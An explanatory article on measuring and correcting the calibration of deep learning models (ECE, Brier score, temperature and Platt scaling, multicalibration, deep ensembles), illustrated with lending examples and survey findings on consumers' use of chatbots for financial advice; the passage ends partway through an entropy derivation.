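# Uncertainty quantification for deep learning in consumer-facing decisions: calibration, ensembles and their limits

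## What is model uncertainty, and why does it matter to a consumer?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how reliable a particular model output is. In deep learning, the model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with internal numbers (weights) that engineers fit to examples. Many networks give a confidence score with each answer, which is the model's estimated probability that the answer is correct. A bank can use this score to decide which loan applications need a human underwriter, and someone asking about a pension would like to use it to decide whether to believe the answer.

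A network's confidence score comes from the same fitted function as its answer, so both can be wrong together. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes a network that is 95% confident in the wrong class. Its output gives false assurance and may go unquestioned, whereas high uncertainty would have let a person step in. The survey's examples of where this matters are autonomous driving, medical diagnostics, environmental monitoring and scientific modelling. A consumer usually has nobody to step in, and often sees only the tone of the reply, not a score.

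### From raw outputs to probabilities

Take a network that sorts loan applications into two classes, "will repay" and "will default". Its last layer produces one number for each class, a logit. A higher logit means more support for the class, but logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. With logit a for repayment and logit b for default,

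probability of repayment = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If a is 3 and b is 0, then e^a is about 20.1 and e^b is 1, so the network assigns a probability of 95.3% to repayment and 4.7% to default. With more classes, the only change is that the denominator has more terms.

These figures are non-negative and sum to one, as probabilities must, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often borrowers default. Doubling every logit the network produces would lower this applicant's predicted chance of default from 4.7% to 0.25% without changing any applicant's predicted class or rank.

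Training sets the scale of the logits. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. With unlimited data, predicting the true frequencies would minimise this penalty. But a training set is finite, and a large network can come close to memorising it. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the penalty further just by enlarging its logits, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1. New applicants then get equally extreme probabilities, but the network classifies them correctly less often.

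Softmax also divides all the probability among the model's classes, which don't include "no comparable case", so an applicant unlike anyone in the training data still gets two probabilities that sum to 100%.

In a chatbot, the classes are tokens (words and fragments of words), and softmax gives the probability that each one comes next. A high probability means that a token is a likely continuation, but it doesn't show that the finished sentence is true.

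### Three cases

A lender's default model predicts the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and the lender acts on that prediction. If the model underestimates the risk, the lender loses money and the borrower ends up with a debt they can't repay. If it overestimates the risk, the applicant goes without a loan they would have repaid, and neither side finds out that the prediction was wrong.

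A chatbot giving financial advice predicts text, and none of its outputs represents "the right choice for this person". The user who acts on the reply bears any loss from a mistake mostly alone. In Britain, someone who follows investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot has no formal route to redress. Only 40% of respondents knew this in *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people that the research firm Yonder ran in April 2026 for the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

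A shopping assistant predicts which product a shopper will click on, buy or rate well. A shopper who follows a poor suggestion pays for a product that doesn't suit them, but the shop that runs the model may lose nothing because it still earns its margin on the sale.

### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs 90. If p is the chance of default, the expected profit is 10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p, which simplifies to 10 − 100p and reaches zero at p = 0.10. Lending is therefore profitable on average only when the chance of default is below 10%.

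Now the model gives an applicant a 5% chance of default. The lender expects a gain of 5 and approves the loan. The true chance for applicants of this kind is 15%, so the expected return is 10 − 15, a loss of 5. Over a thousand such loans, 850 borrowers repay and bring in 8,500, while 150 default and cost the lender 13,500. The lender loses 5,000 instead of gaining the 5,000 it expected.

If the true default risk had been 8%, the model would still have been too optimistic, but the lender would have earned 2 per loan on average and would have been right to approve it. An error in the estimated risk changes the decision only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, which depends on the stakes. If a default cost 40 instead of 90, lending would be profitable below a 20% risk, so a lender who mistook a 15% risk for 5% would earn less than expected but still make money. A person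 who asks a chatbot whether to cash in a pension faces a similar threshold, usually without knowing the payoffs or the odds.

### The basic terms

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the lender's model were calibrated, about 5% of the loans it gives a 5% chance of default would default. Calibration is a property of groups, since a single borrower either repays or does not, and one default cannot prove a 5% estimate wrong. The lender's model is overconfident because it gives a 95% chance of repayment to borrowers of whom only 85% repay.

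Failure detection is how well a confidence score separates right outputs from wrong ones, regardless of its calibration. Suppose 8% of all applicants default and a model gives every applicant a risk of 8%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a lender tell a good loan from a bad one. A second model gives each applicant exactly a third of their true risk. It ranks applicants correctly, but a lender who takes its figures at face value and accepts stated risks of up to 10% will lend to applicants whose true risk is as high as 30%, on whom the expected loss is 20. Once someone notices the error, multiplying the second model's figures by three corrects it. The first model can't be corrected by rescaling because its figures contain no information about which applicants are riskier.

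Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty is what more training data would not remove, given the information the model has about each case. For example, two applicants may submit identical files, but only one falls ill the next year. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. An example is a chatbot's uncertainty about a pension scheme that its training text hardly mentions. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and inputs its designers choose.

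The division can be awkward to apply to financial advice. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, by the finance professor Pawan Jain, opens with an imagined retiree who asks a chatbot when to claim Social Security. She gets a calm, confident answer that may not account for a younger spouse in poor health, which can reverse the calculation. If she never mentioned the spouse, more training data would not supply that fact, so by the definition her uncertainty is aleatoric and irreducible, even though the chatbot could remove it by asking her one question.

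Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is used on and those it was trained or calibrated on. For a shopping assistant trained on data from ordinary months, December brings such a shift because people are buying for others. In lending, a recession can raise the default rate to 15% among borrowers for whom the model's estimate of 5% used to be accurate. The model would still estimate 5%, and the lender could not detect the error from last year's calibration check.

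### Wrong advice, and advice that serves someone else

Confidence scores are meant to catch wrong outputs. The worst of these is the high-certainty error, a wrong output that the uncertainty measure in use rates as high confidence. Chatbot advice often comes with no such measure, so the user can judge it only by its fluency. Jain calls financial advice a credence good, meaning that the buyer often cannot judge its quality even afterwards. A bad tax move may surface only at an audit, and a bad plan for drawing down savings only when the market falls. In his view, an obvious blunder is fairly safe because it prompts people to consult a professional, while a polished error keeps them from doing so.

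In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 US adults write their own prompts about spending and investing. They gave these prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated the lifetimes of people who followed the replies. Following the advice would have moved most respondents closer to what economists recommend. In the simulation, nearly everyone had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and people held broad share funds that they trimmed after 45. The advice was worse after a job loss, when it called for sharp cuts in spending even for people who had enough savings to get through. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results overall.

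GPT-5.2 also recommended a larger share of stocks to men than to women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical prompts.

This fits Jain's claim that chatbots handle routine matters well and unusual ones badly, though losing a job is not very unusual. He also claims that AI can be most confident where it is least informed, but the simulations don't test this because they concern the content of the advice, not the confidence behind it. WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) includes one planner's anecdote, which illustrates the second claim but can't establish it. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told an AI model that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. By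 her account, the model stated with certainty that she needed to be an S corporation, a form with some tax advantages.

The other failure is the manipulative recommendation, which steers a person toward another party's interest by means the person does not notice or would reject. Here a confidence score can be accurate without showing whether the advice serves the person. Suppose a shopping assistant predicts a 90% chance that a shopper will buy the more expensive of two kettles, and nine in ten such shoppers do. Its predictions are very well calibrated, but they don't measure whether the cheaper kettle would have served the shopper better.

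A commercial incentive can link the two failures. Jain argues that a company that earns revenue by holding attention has a reason to make its tool sound confident, because confidence keeps users on the platform. Choukhmane and colleagues considered a related worry, that models built for engagement would tell people what they want to hear, and found that the advice often matched standard guidance instead. But they tested general-purpose models, so the result is only weak reassurance about a retailer's assistant. UK consumers fear both failures about equally. Yonder found that 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than them, and 62% that it would make mistakes that cost them money. Neither figure measures how often these failures happen.

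### How many people take a chatbot's advice

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information and 20% use them to get medical advice. By August 2024, a third of adults had used one. Pew's list of purposes did not include money or shopping.

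Estimates of the share of people who use AI for financial advice run from 7% to more than half. The low figure comes from the Financial Health Network's US survey, in which the share who had used a chatbot for financial advice rose from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2025 (Walster and Waters, *The Early Adopters*). *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports a Gallup study with Edward Jones, a firm that sells the services of human advisers. In that study, three-quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those had asked an AI tool, which is 13% or 14% of all adults. This figure deserves more weight than most because Gallup surveyed 5,075 people from a probability-based panel in March and April 2026 (The Commercial Record, 2026). Yonder's figure for the UK is 16%.

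Company surveys give much higher figures. EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) gives 49% across 23 countries, and WLRN cites 40% from the data firm J.D. Power. *How AI is changing financial customer behaviour* (2026), from the market-research firm STRAT7, puts the share of UK adults using AI platforms for "financial questions" at 55%, in the same month that Yonder found 16%. Wording probably explains much of that gap, because a financial question can be almost anything, while Yonder asked about help with particular tasks such as budgeting, debt and tax. On the narrower wording, roughly one adult in seven in the US and one in six in the UK use AI for help with their finances.

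Among UK consumers who used AI when choosing a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, compared its advice with other sources, and at most a quarter followed the suggestion. Only 20% of all UK consumers trust AI tools to admit when they do not know something. Regular users who do trust AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them are more likely to overestimate their protection, with 39% believing they could complain if investment advice went wrong, compared with 18% of more sceptical users. Gallup found somewhat higher AI use among financially stressed Americans who seek guidance (21%) than among the financially comfortable (15%), so the people least able to absorb a mistake are, if anything, more likely to ask AI.

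Nobody has measured well how much money consumers have lost by following chatbots' financial advice. Jain cites a 2025 survey in which 19% of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 this way. Censuswide ran the survey for Pearl.com, which sells AI answers backed by human experts (FA Magazine, 2025) and so has a commercial interest in the result. The figure is also hard to believe, because if it is a share of all adults, more Americans had lost money on chatbot advice than had ever taken any, according to the Financial Health Network's count for that year. Jain suspects the survey undercounts losses because people report only the ones they notice. That is a fair point, but people may also blame a chatbot for market losses they would have suffered anyway.

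Other firms report better results. NerdWallet, a personal-finance site that financial companies pay, reports that 29% of Americans who acted on a chatbot's advice say it hurt their finances and 39% say it helped. Khaleej Times' *Struggling with money?* (2025) describes a survey by Intuit Credit Karma, another personal-finance company, in which around 80% of those who acted on AI advice said their situation had improved, and more than half said they had made a poor decision or a mistake in trying to follow it. One person can truthfully give both answers, since someone can make a mistake and still end up better off, and neither answer measures how much they gained or lost.

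## How is calibration measured, and how can it be repaired?

To check calibration, an analyst needs cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. A lender can take last year's loans and compare the share of borrowers who defaulted with the risk its model predicted, though this record leaves out the applicants the lender refused.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

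A reliability diagram plots how often a model is right at each level of confidence. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and draws a bar for each bin to show the share of its predictions that were right. For a calibrated model, the bars follow the diagonal. A bar below the diagonal means the model is overconfident, or right less often than its confidence scores imply, and a bar above it means the model is underconfident. The bins can cover equal ranges of confidence or hold equal numbers of predictions, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains. With equal ranges, the bars don't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between a bar and the diagonal may come from only a few predictions.

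The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₖ the number in bin k, accₖ the share of them that were right and confₖ their average confidence.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 95%, and 90% of those are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 70%, and 75% of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in both bins, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Taking absolute values matters here because the model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Its average confidence is 85% and its overall accuracy is 84%, so comparing only the averages would show a gap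 of just 0.01.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A model that gives 80% for every case and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, although it is as uninformative as the earlier model that gave every applicant the same risk. To catch this, analysts use scores that compare each probability with its own outcome. The two most common are the Brier score and log loss:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

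log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The Brier score and log loss both compare pᵢ, the stated probability of an event, with yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a borrower a 95% chance of repaying and the borrower defaults, the Brier penalty is 0.90 and the log loss is 3.0. If the model had given 99.9%, the Brier penalty would rise only to 0.998, but the log loss would more than double, to 6.9. The Brier penalty for a single yes-or-no event can't exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate it.

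Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance of default is q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. For a borrower whose true risk is 15%, the expected penalty is 0.1375 for reporting 5% and 0.1275 for reporting 15%. Absolute error lacks this property because its expected value for the same borrower, 0.15 + 0.7p, is lowest at p = 0. A model would therefore score best by reporting that such borrowers never default.

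The expected score under any proper rule is the sum of a calibration error and a remainder. The remainder is the score the model would get if each of its probabilities were replaced with the frequency observed among cases given that probability. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to build a new measure of calibration. In the example of 1,000 predictions, the Brier score is 0.1315. Changing 95% to 90% and 70% to 75% would lower it to 0.1290, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.0025. A model that gave 84% for every case would be uninformative and have a worse Brier score, 0.1344, but its ECE would be zero, better than the original model's.

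*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of constant predictor to show that ECE is not a proper score. The Brier score is proper, but it can't replace ECE as a measure of calibration because it also improves when a model becomes more accurate. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) makes this point about log loss too. A lender comparing two models needs a proper score to choose between them and a reliability diagram to check whether the chosen model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

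### How the bins change the answer

ECE also depends on the bins. If the analyst put all 1,000 predictions in the example into one wide bin, the two gaps would mostly cancel and the ECE would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. Narrow bins can inflate the ECE because each holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model has 25 predictions at 90% in a bin, the share that turn out right will differ from 90% by nearly five percentage points on average, by chance alone. If every bin is like this, the model gets an ECE of about 0.05, the same as the miscalibrated model in the example.

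*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared variants of one family of image classifiers to see whether the more accurate ones were better or worse calibrated. Changing the number of bins could reverse the answer, because chance inflates ECE more for less accurate models. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), however, the ranking of recalibration methods stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins. That study concerned models that label every pixel of an image, so its bins probably held far more cases than a lender's would.

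Without bins, ECE can change sharply when predictions barely change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with an example that also applies to lending. Suppose that half of all applicants default, that their files determine who will, and that the model gives everyone a 50% chance of default. Its ECE is zero. If we add a different, tiny amount to each prediction, each one belongs to a single applicant, who either defaults or doesn't, so the exact ECE jumps to 0.5. Because of such jumps, no method can estimate the exact ECE reliably from a finite sample without some assumption about the data, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes. The usual assumption is that cases with nearly equal scores have nearly equal risks.

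Smoothed measures build in that assumption by averaging the outcomes of all cases at each level of confidence, giving more weight to cases with scores near that level. The reliability diagram becomes a curve instead of a row of bars. Instead of bins, the analyst must choose a bandwidth, which sets how far the averaging reaches. SmoothECE, a measure by Błasiok and Nakkiran, sets the bandwidth automatically, but an uninformative model can still score well on it. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that SmoothECE's plots leave out sharpness, roughly how informative the predictions are, which makes some recalibration methods hard to compare.

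*V-ECE* estimates calibration error by fitting a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the data and measuring how much the correction improves a proper score on the rest. This requires neither bins nor a bandwidth. An imperfect correction removes only some of the error, so the method understates it on average, whereas binned ECE tends to overstate it. On test problems with a known calibration error, Berta and colleagues found the method among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class tasks.

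### Temperature scaling

The most common repair for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax step. For example, a network that sorts customers' questions into three topics might produce logits of 4, 1 and 0 for one question. At T = 1, which changes nothing, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they sum to one before rounding). At T = 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The first topic is still the top prediction, but with much less confidence. A temperature below 1 increases confidence, so at T = 0.62 the top probability rises to 0.99.

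Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases held back from training. The network's weights don't change, and neither does its accuracy, because dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest. Clarté and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, which sets T so that average confidence on the held-back cases equals accuracy. Across eight pairings of network and image dataset, ECE ranged from 2.6% to 19.9% before scaling, from 1.5% to 5.3% with the usual rule, and from 1.3% to 4.8% with theirs.

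The Brier score improved less. For one of those networks, a 20-layer model sorting photographs into ten classes, temperature scaling cut ECE from 5.3% to 1.9% but the Brier score only from 20.0% to 19.4%. Most of the score came from the network's limited ability to tell the classes apart, which temperature scaling cannot improve.

### From overconfident networks to underconfident ones

Temperature scaling became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared older and newer networks. A 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks, but the 2017 paper found that newer, larger networks were not well calibrated. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, had an average confidence that roughly matched its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer ResNet, a newer type of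 network, was more accurate but far too confident. Most of the networks tested, for text as well as images, had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%.

| Network and task | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers: photographs, 100 classes | 16.53% | 1.26% | 4.99% |
| LeNet, 5 layers: the same photographs | 4.85% | 2.02% | 2.35% |
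| ResNet, 152 layers: photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.77% |
| Text network: news articles, 20 topics | 8.02% | 4.11% | 5.52% |
| Text network: film reviews, 2 classes | 6.63% | 1.84% | 1.65% |
| Text network: Reuters news, 8 topics | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.15% |

*Results from Guo and colleagues, measured with 15 bins. Isotonic regression is an alternative repair described below.*

They linked the overconfidence to three changes in how engineers built networks. Networks had grown deeper and wider. Many used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Engineers had also largely given up weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They proposed the mechanism described earlier, in which a network that already classifies its training examples correctly goes on enlarging its logits. One training run showed this in its late stages, when the network's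 probability estimates for new images got worse, as measured by log loss, while its share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%.

Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, and model size can't be the only one. Clarté and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that even simple regression models with fewer parameters than data points can be overconfident.

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the newest were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer were among the best. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Larger models within a family still tended to be slightly worse calibrated, while the amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. One ResNet variant had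 an ECE of 0.0185 after pretraining on either 1.3 million or 300 million images, with temperature scaling applied in both cases. These results led the researchers to suspect that a network's architecture affects calibration more than its size or training data does, though they didn't isolate the feature responsible.

They also asked whether a user should prefer the more accurate of two models or the better calibrated one. In their example, the operator could pay a fixed cost to set aside the least certain predictions. The more accurate model had the lower total cost unless the operator set aside more than about 70% of cases. This result depends on the costs they assumed, but it is a useful caution against choosing a model for its ECE.

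More recent image networks are often underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in three newer designs tested on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, making ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two. The researchers did not test why the newer networks are underconfident, but they name heavier regularisation, the use of training techniques that keep a network from fitting its examples too closely, as one possible reason.

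Two medical studies from 2026 also found underconfidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), networks that classify brain scans needed a temperature of about 0.62, which lowered their ECE from roughly 0.07 to 0.02. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), temperatures below 1 improved the Brier scores of three networks that classify cervical cell samples by 35% to 53%. But *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found that all seven models it covered, which build three-dimensional scenes from images, were overconfident wherever the data allowed a check, most of all where their confidence was highest. A network's age or accuracy doesn't show whether it is overconfident or underconfident, so a company has to measure its own model on its own cases.

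Correcting underconfidence, unlike correcting overconfidence, makes a model more confident in its wrong predictions, because a temperature below 1 raises the top probability in every case. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports this effect in chest X-ray models with temperatures between about 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers fitted these temperatures on one collection of X-rays and applied them to another. ECE improved in only some cases, while confidence in wrong predictions rose in all of them. The mixed ECE results were partly due to the change of collection, since calibration often fails to carry over to new data. But the rise in confidence follows from the arithmetic and would happen on familiar data too. ECE can therefore fall while mistakes become more persuasive, so anyone worried about high-certainty errors should measure confidence on wrong answers separately.

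### Other ways to correct confidence

Temperature scaling can fully correct a model's errors only if they are symmetrical around 50%, and in lending they often aren't. In a two-class task, the model's logit z is the logarithm of the odds, and dividing it by the temperature T moves every probability toward 50% or away from it. Suppose borrowers to whom a model gives a 5% risk default 15% of the time. A temperature of about 1.7 corrects their estimates, but it leaves a stated risk of 50% unchanged and lowers a stated 80% to 69%. If defaults have risen among all borrowers, the 80% estimate should have been raised.

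Platt scaling can handle this case because it fits two numbers instead of one. It multiplies the logit z by a and adds b, so the corrected probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)). Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. With a = 1 and b = 1.21, a stated risk of 5% becomes 15%, 50% becomes 77% and 80% becomes 93%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits a step function that never decreases to the held-back outcomes. Suppose three equally large groups of borrowers have stated risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, and their observed default rates are 4%, 12% and 9%. The last two rates are out of order, so the method merges those groups and gives both their average, 10.5%. Isotonic regression can correct errors of almost any shape, but with few cases it fits chance variation.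 It also creates ties, so the lender loses whatever information separated the 10% borrowers from the 20% ones.

More flexible methods need more data and can make calibration worse without it. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling to many classes, fits 10,100 parameters for a task with 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 held-back images, it raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 25.5%. With enough data, a more flexible method can outperform a simpler one. Hekler and colleagues found that a version of isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on their four medical datasets.

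The evidence closest to lending comes from *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. About 1,750 of these used tabular data, the rows and columns in which lenders keep their records. The researchers judged each method by how much it improved a proper score, so a method gained nothing by making probabilities calibrated but uninformative. Methods that adjust probabilities along a smooth curve did better than methods that sort them into bins. General-purpose learning algorithms, which can fit almost any correction, were not competitive.

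Engineers can also discourage overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces the targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme values. In a two-class task with a common setting, the target for the correct class is 95% instead of 100%, so enlarging the logits without limit no longer lowers the loss. Focal loss multiplies the usual penalty, −ln p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a number the engineer picks. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently then count for little, which also weakens the push toward extreme probabilities.

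Neither label smoothing nor focal loss is minimised by predicting the true probabilities, even with unlimited data. If the true probability of repayment is 85%, the prediction that minimises the loss is 81.5% under this label smoothing and about 66% under focal loss with γ = 2. Both methods lower confidence to offset the overconfidence that training tends to produce, so they would worsen the calibration of a network that is already underconfident. They also require retraining, which a firm that rents its model from a supplier usually can't do. Such a firm can still apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression if the model gives it probabilities.

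### What one correction for everyone cannot do

A lender often cares less about the exact risk than about who is riskier than whom. In a two-class task, temperature scaling can't change that order, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the larger one larger. The same goes for Platt scaling as long as a is positive, and isotonic regression can create ties but never swap two applicants. If a model ranks a reliable borrower below an unreliable one, all three methods preserve the mistake. (With three or more classes, a new temperature can change which of two cases has the higher top probability, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. The effect is incidental and doesn't come from any new information about the cases.)

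A single correction applied to all predictions also can't fix miscalibration within subgroups. Suppose a model gives a large set of customers a 90% chance of repayment. Four-fifths of them repay 96% of the time and the other fifth only 66% of the time, so 90% repay overall and the reliability diagram is perfect at that point. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for a repaid loan and −90 for a default, the lender expects to break even on each loan, but it earns an average of 6 on loans to the larger group and loses an average of 24 on loans to the smaller one. Customers in the larger group look riskier than they are and may have to pay more or go without a loan, while about a third of those in the smaller group take on debts they can't repay. Temperature scaling can't correct this because it has to change every 90% prediction in the same way, and 90% is already right on average.

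The 3D reconstruction audit found the same limit in a very different setting. Its correction used two fitted numbers per model and dataset. This removed most of the overconfidence across a whole dataset but was still wrong for individual scenes.

Multicalibration is the main response to this problem. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed that a model's probabilities should match observed frequencies within every group in a large specified collection, as well as overall. The groups can overlap, so one borrower may count as a woman, a renter and a person under 30. Typically, an analyst divides each group into bins by predicted risk, finds the bin with the largest gap between prediction and outcome across all groups, shifts the predictions there to close the gap, and repeats until no large gap remains. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes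 a practical version that records each shift and applies the whole list, in order, to new cases. Because the shifts depend on group membership as well as the original score, customers to whom the model first gave the same 90% can end up with different predictions.

The method needs a great deal of data. Estimating a repayment rate near 90% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 225 loans. A group divided into ten bins therefore needs about 2,250 loans with known outcomes, and if the group makes up 1% of customers, the lender needs records on about 225,000 people. Every group needs this many loans, and a mortgage's outcome may take years to appear. The amount of data needed also grows with the number of classes. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls full multicalibration practically infeasible with more than a few classes, though a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether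 a borrower will default, avoids this problem.

Small groups also make hidden miscalibration hard to measure. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) tested several models and corrections on US census data and on data from a 1998 prediction contest. In most cases the calibration error within groups was significantly larger than the error for the whole population, so checking only the whole population misses some miscalibration. But the measures consisted mostly of noise unless the researchers gave less weight to groups whose results could easily be due to chance. They also found plain isotonic regression a strong baseline, which suggests that a lender should fix overall errors before working on group-specific ones.

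Public data are of limited help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) includes a test on 114,185 US mortgage applications, grouped by the ethnicity, sex and race of applicants and co-applicants, and reports the calibration error for the group where it is largest. The outcome is whether the lender approved the mortgage. A model could predict approvals accurately for every group and still misjudge who would repay, because past approvals include lenders' errors.

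*Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that multicalibration can miss groups that nobody specified in advance, and proposes looking for candidate groups in the patterns the model has learned. A lender that checks calibration by sex, race and age may still make miscalibrated predictions for people with irregular incomes if it didn't think to check them or doesn't record how they earn their money.

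## What do ensembles add, and when do their members fail together?

A deep ensemble can show whether networks trained on the same data give different answers, which recalibrating a single network can't do. It consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. The average of their predictions is the forecast, and the differences between their predictions are a sign of uncertainty.

### How a deep ensemble works

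Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Choose the number of networks, M. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order, using a proper scoring rule such as log loss as the penalty.
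4. Optionally, train on slightly altered copies of the examples as well. The change is about 1% of each input's range, in the direction that raises the network's penalty, and it encourages similar predictions for nearly identical cases.
5. For a new case, run all M networks and average their probabilities.

Older ensemble methods often gave each member a random resample of the data. A resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples on average, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. Different starting weights and a different order of examples made the members vary enough without it.

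An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and computation of one, although the networks can run in parallel. A lender with a small model for predicting loan defaults can probably afford that, but training five copies of a large chatbot would be extremely expensive. Engineers can train a single network to imitate the ensemble's average, but a network that learns only the average doesn't show how much the members disagreed.

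The first experiments compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions with one network while randomly switching off parts of it. On ten datasets with numerical targets, such as house prices and energy use, the ensembles matched or beat dropout on log loss in nearly every case, though their point predictions were sometimes slightly worse. On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, with a log loss of 0.96. Five networks together misclassified 19.1%, with a log loss of 0.81, and ten misclassified 18.7%, with a log loss of 0.79, so most of the improvement came from the first five.

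Another test showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, so every answer they could give was wrong. The averaged predictions became less certain as the ensemble grew, while dropout remained very confident about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. They had all learned the digit from the same images, so their different starting weights did not prevent them from making the same mistake.

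### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a prediction that gives probability pₖ to class k, it is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the prediction is certain, to 1 bit, when it is 50–50. Let pₘₖ be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let p̄ₖ be the average over the M members. The entropy of the average prediction is then

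H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂ p̄ₖ.

The second form just writes out the first p̄ₖ as an average. Subtracting the average entropy of the members leaves

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂ (pₘₖ / p̄ₖ).

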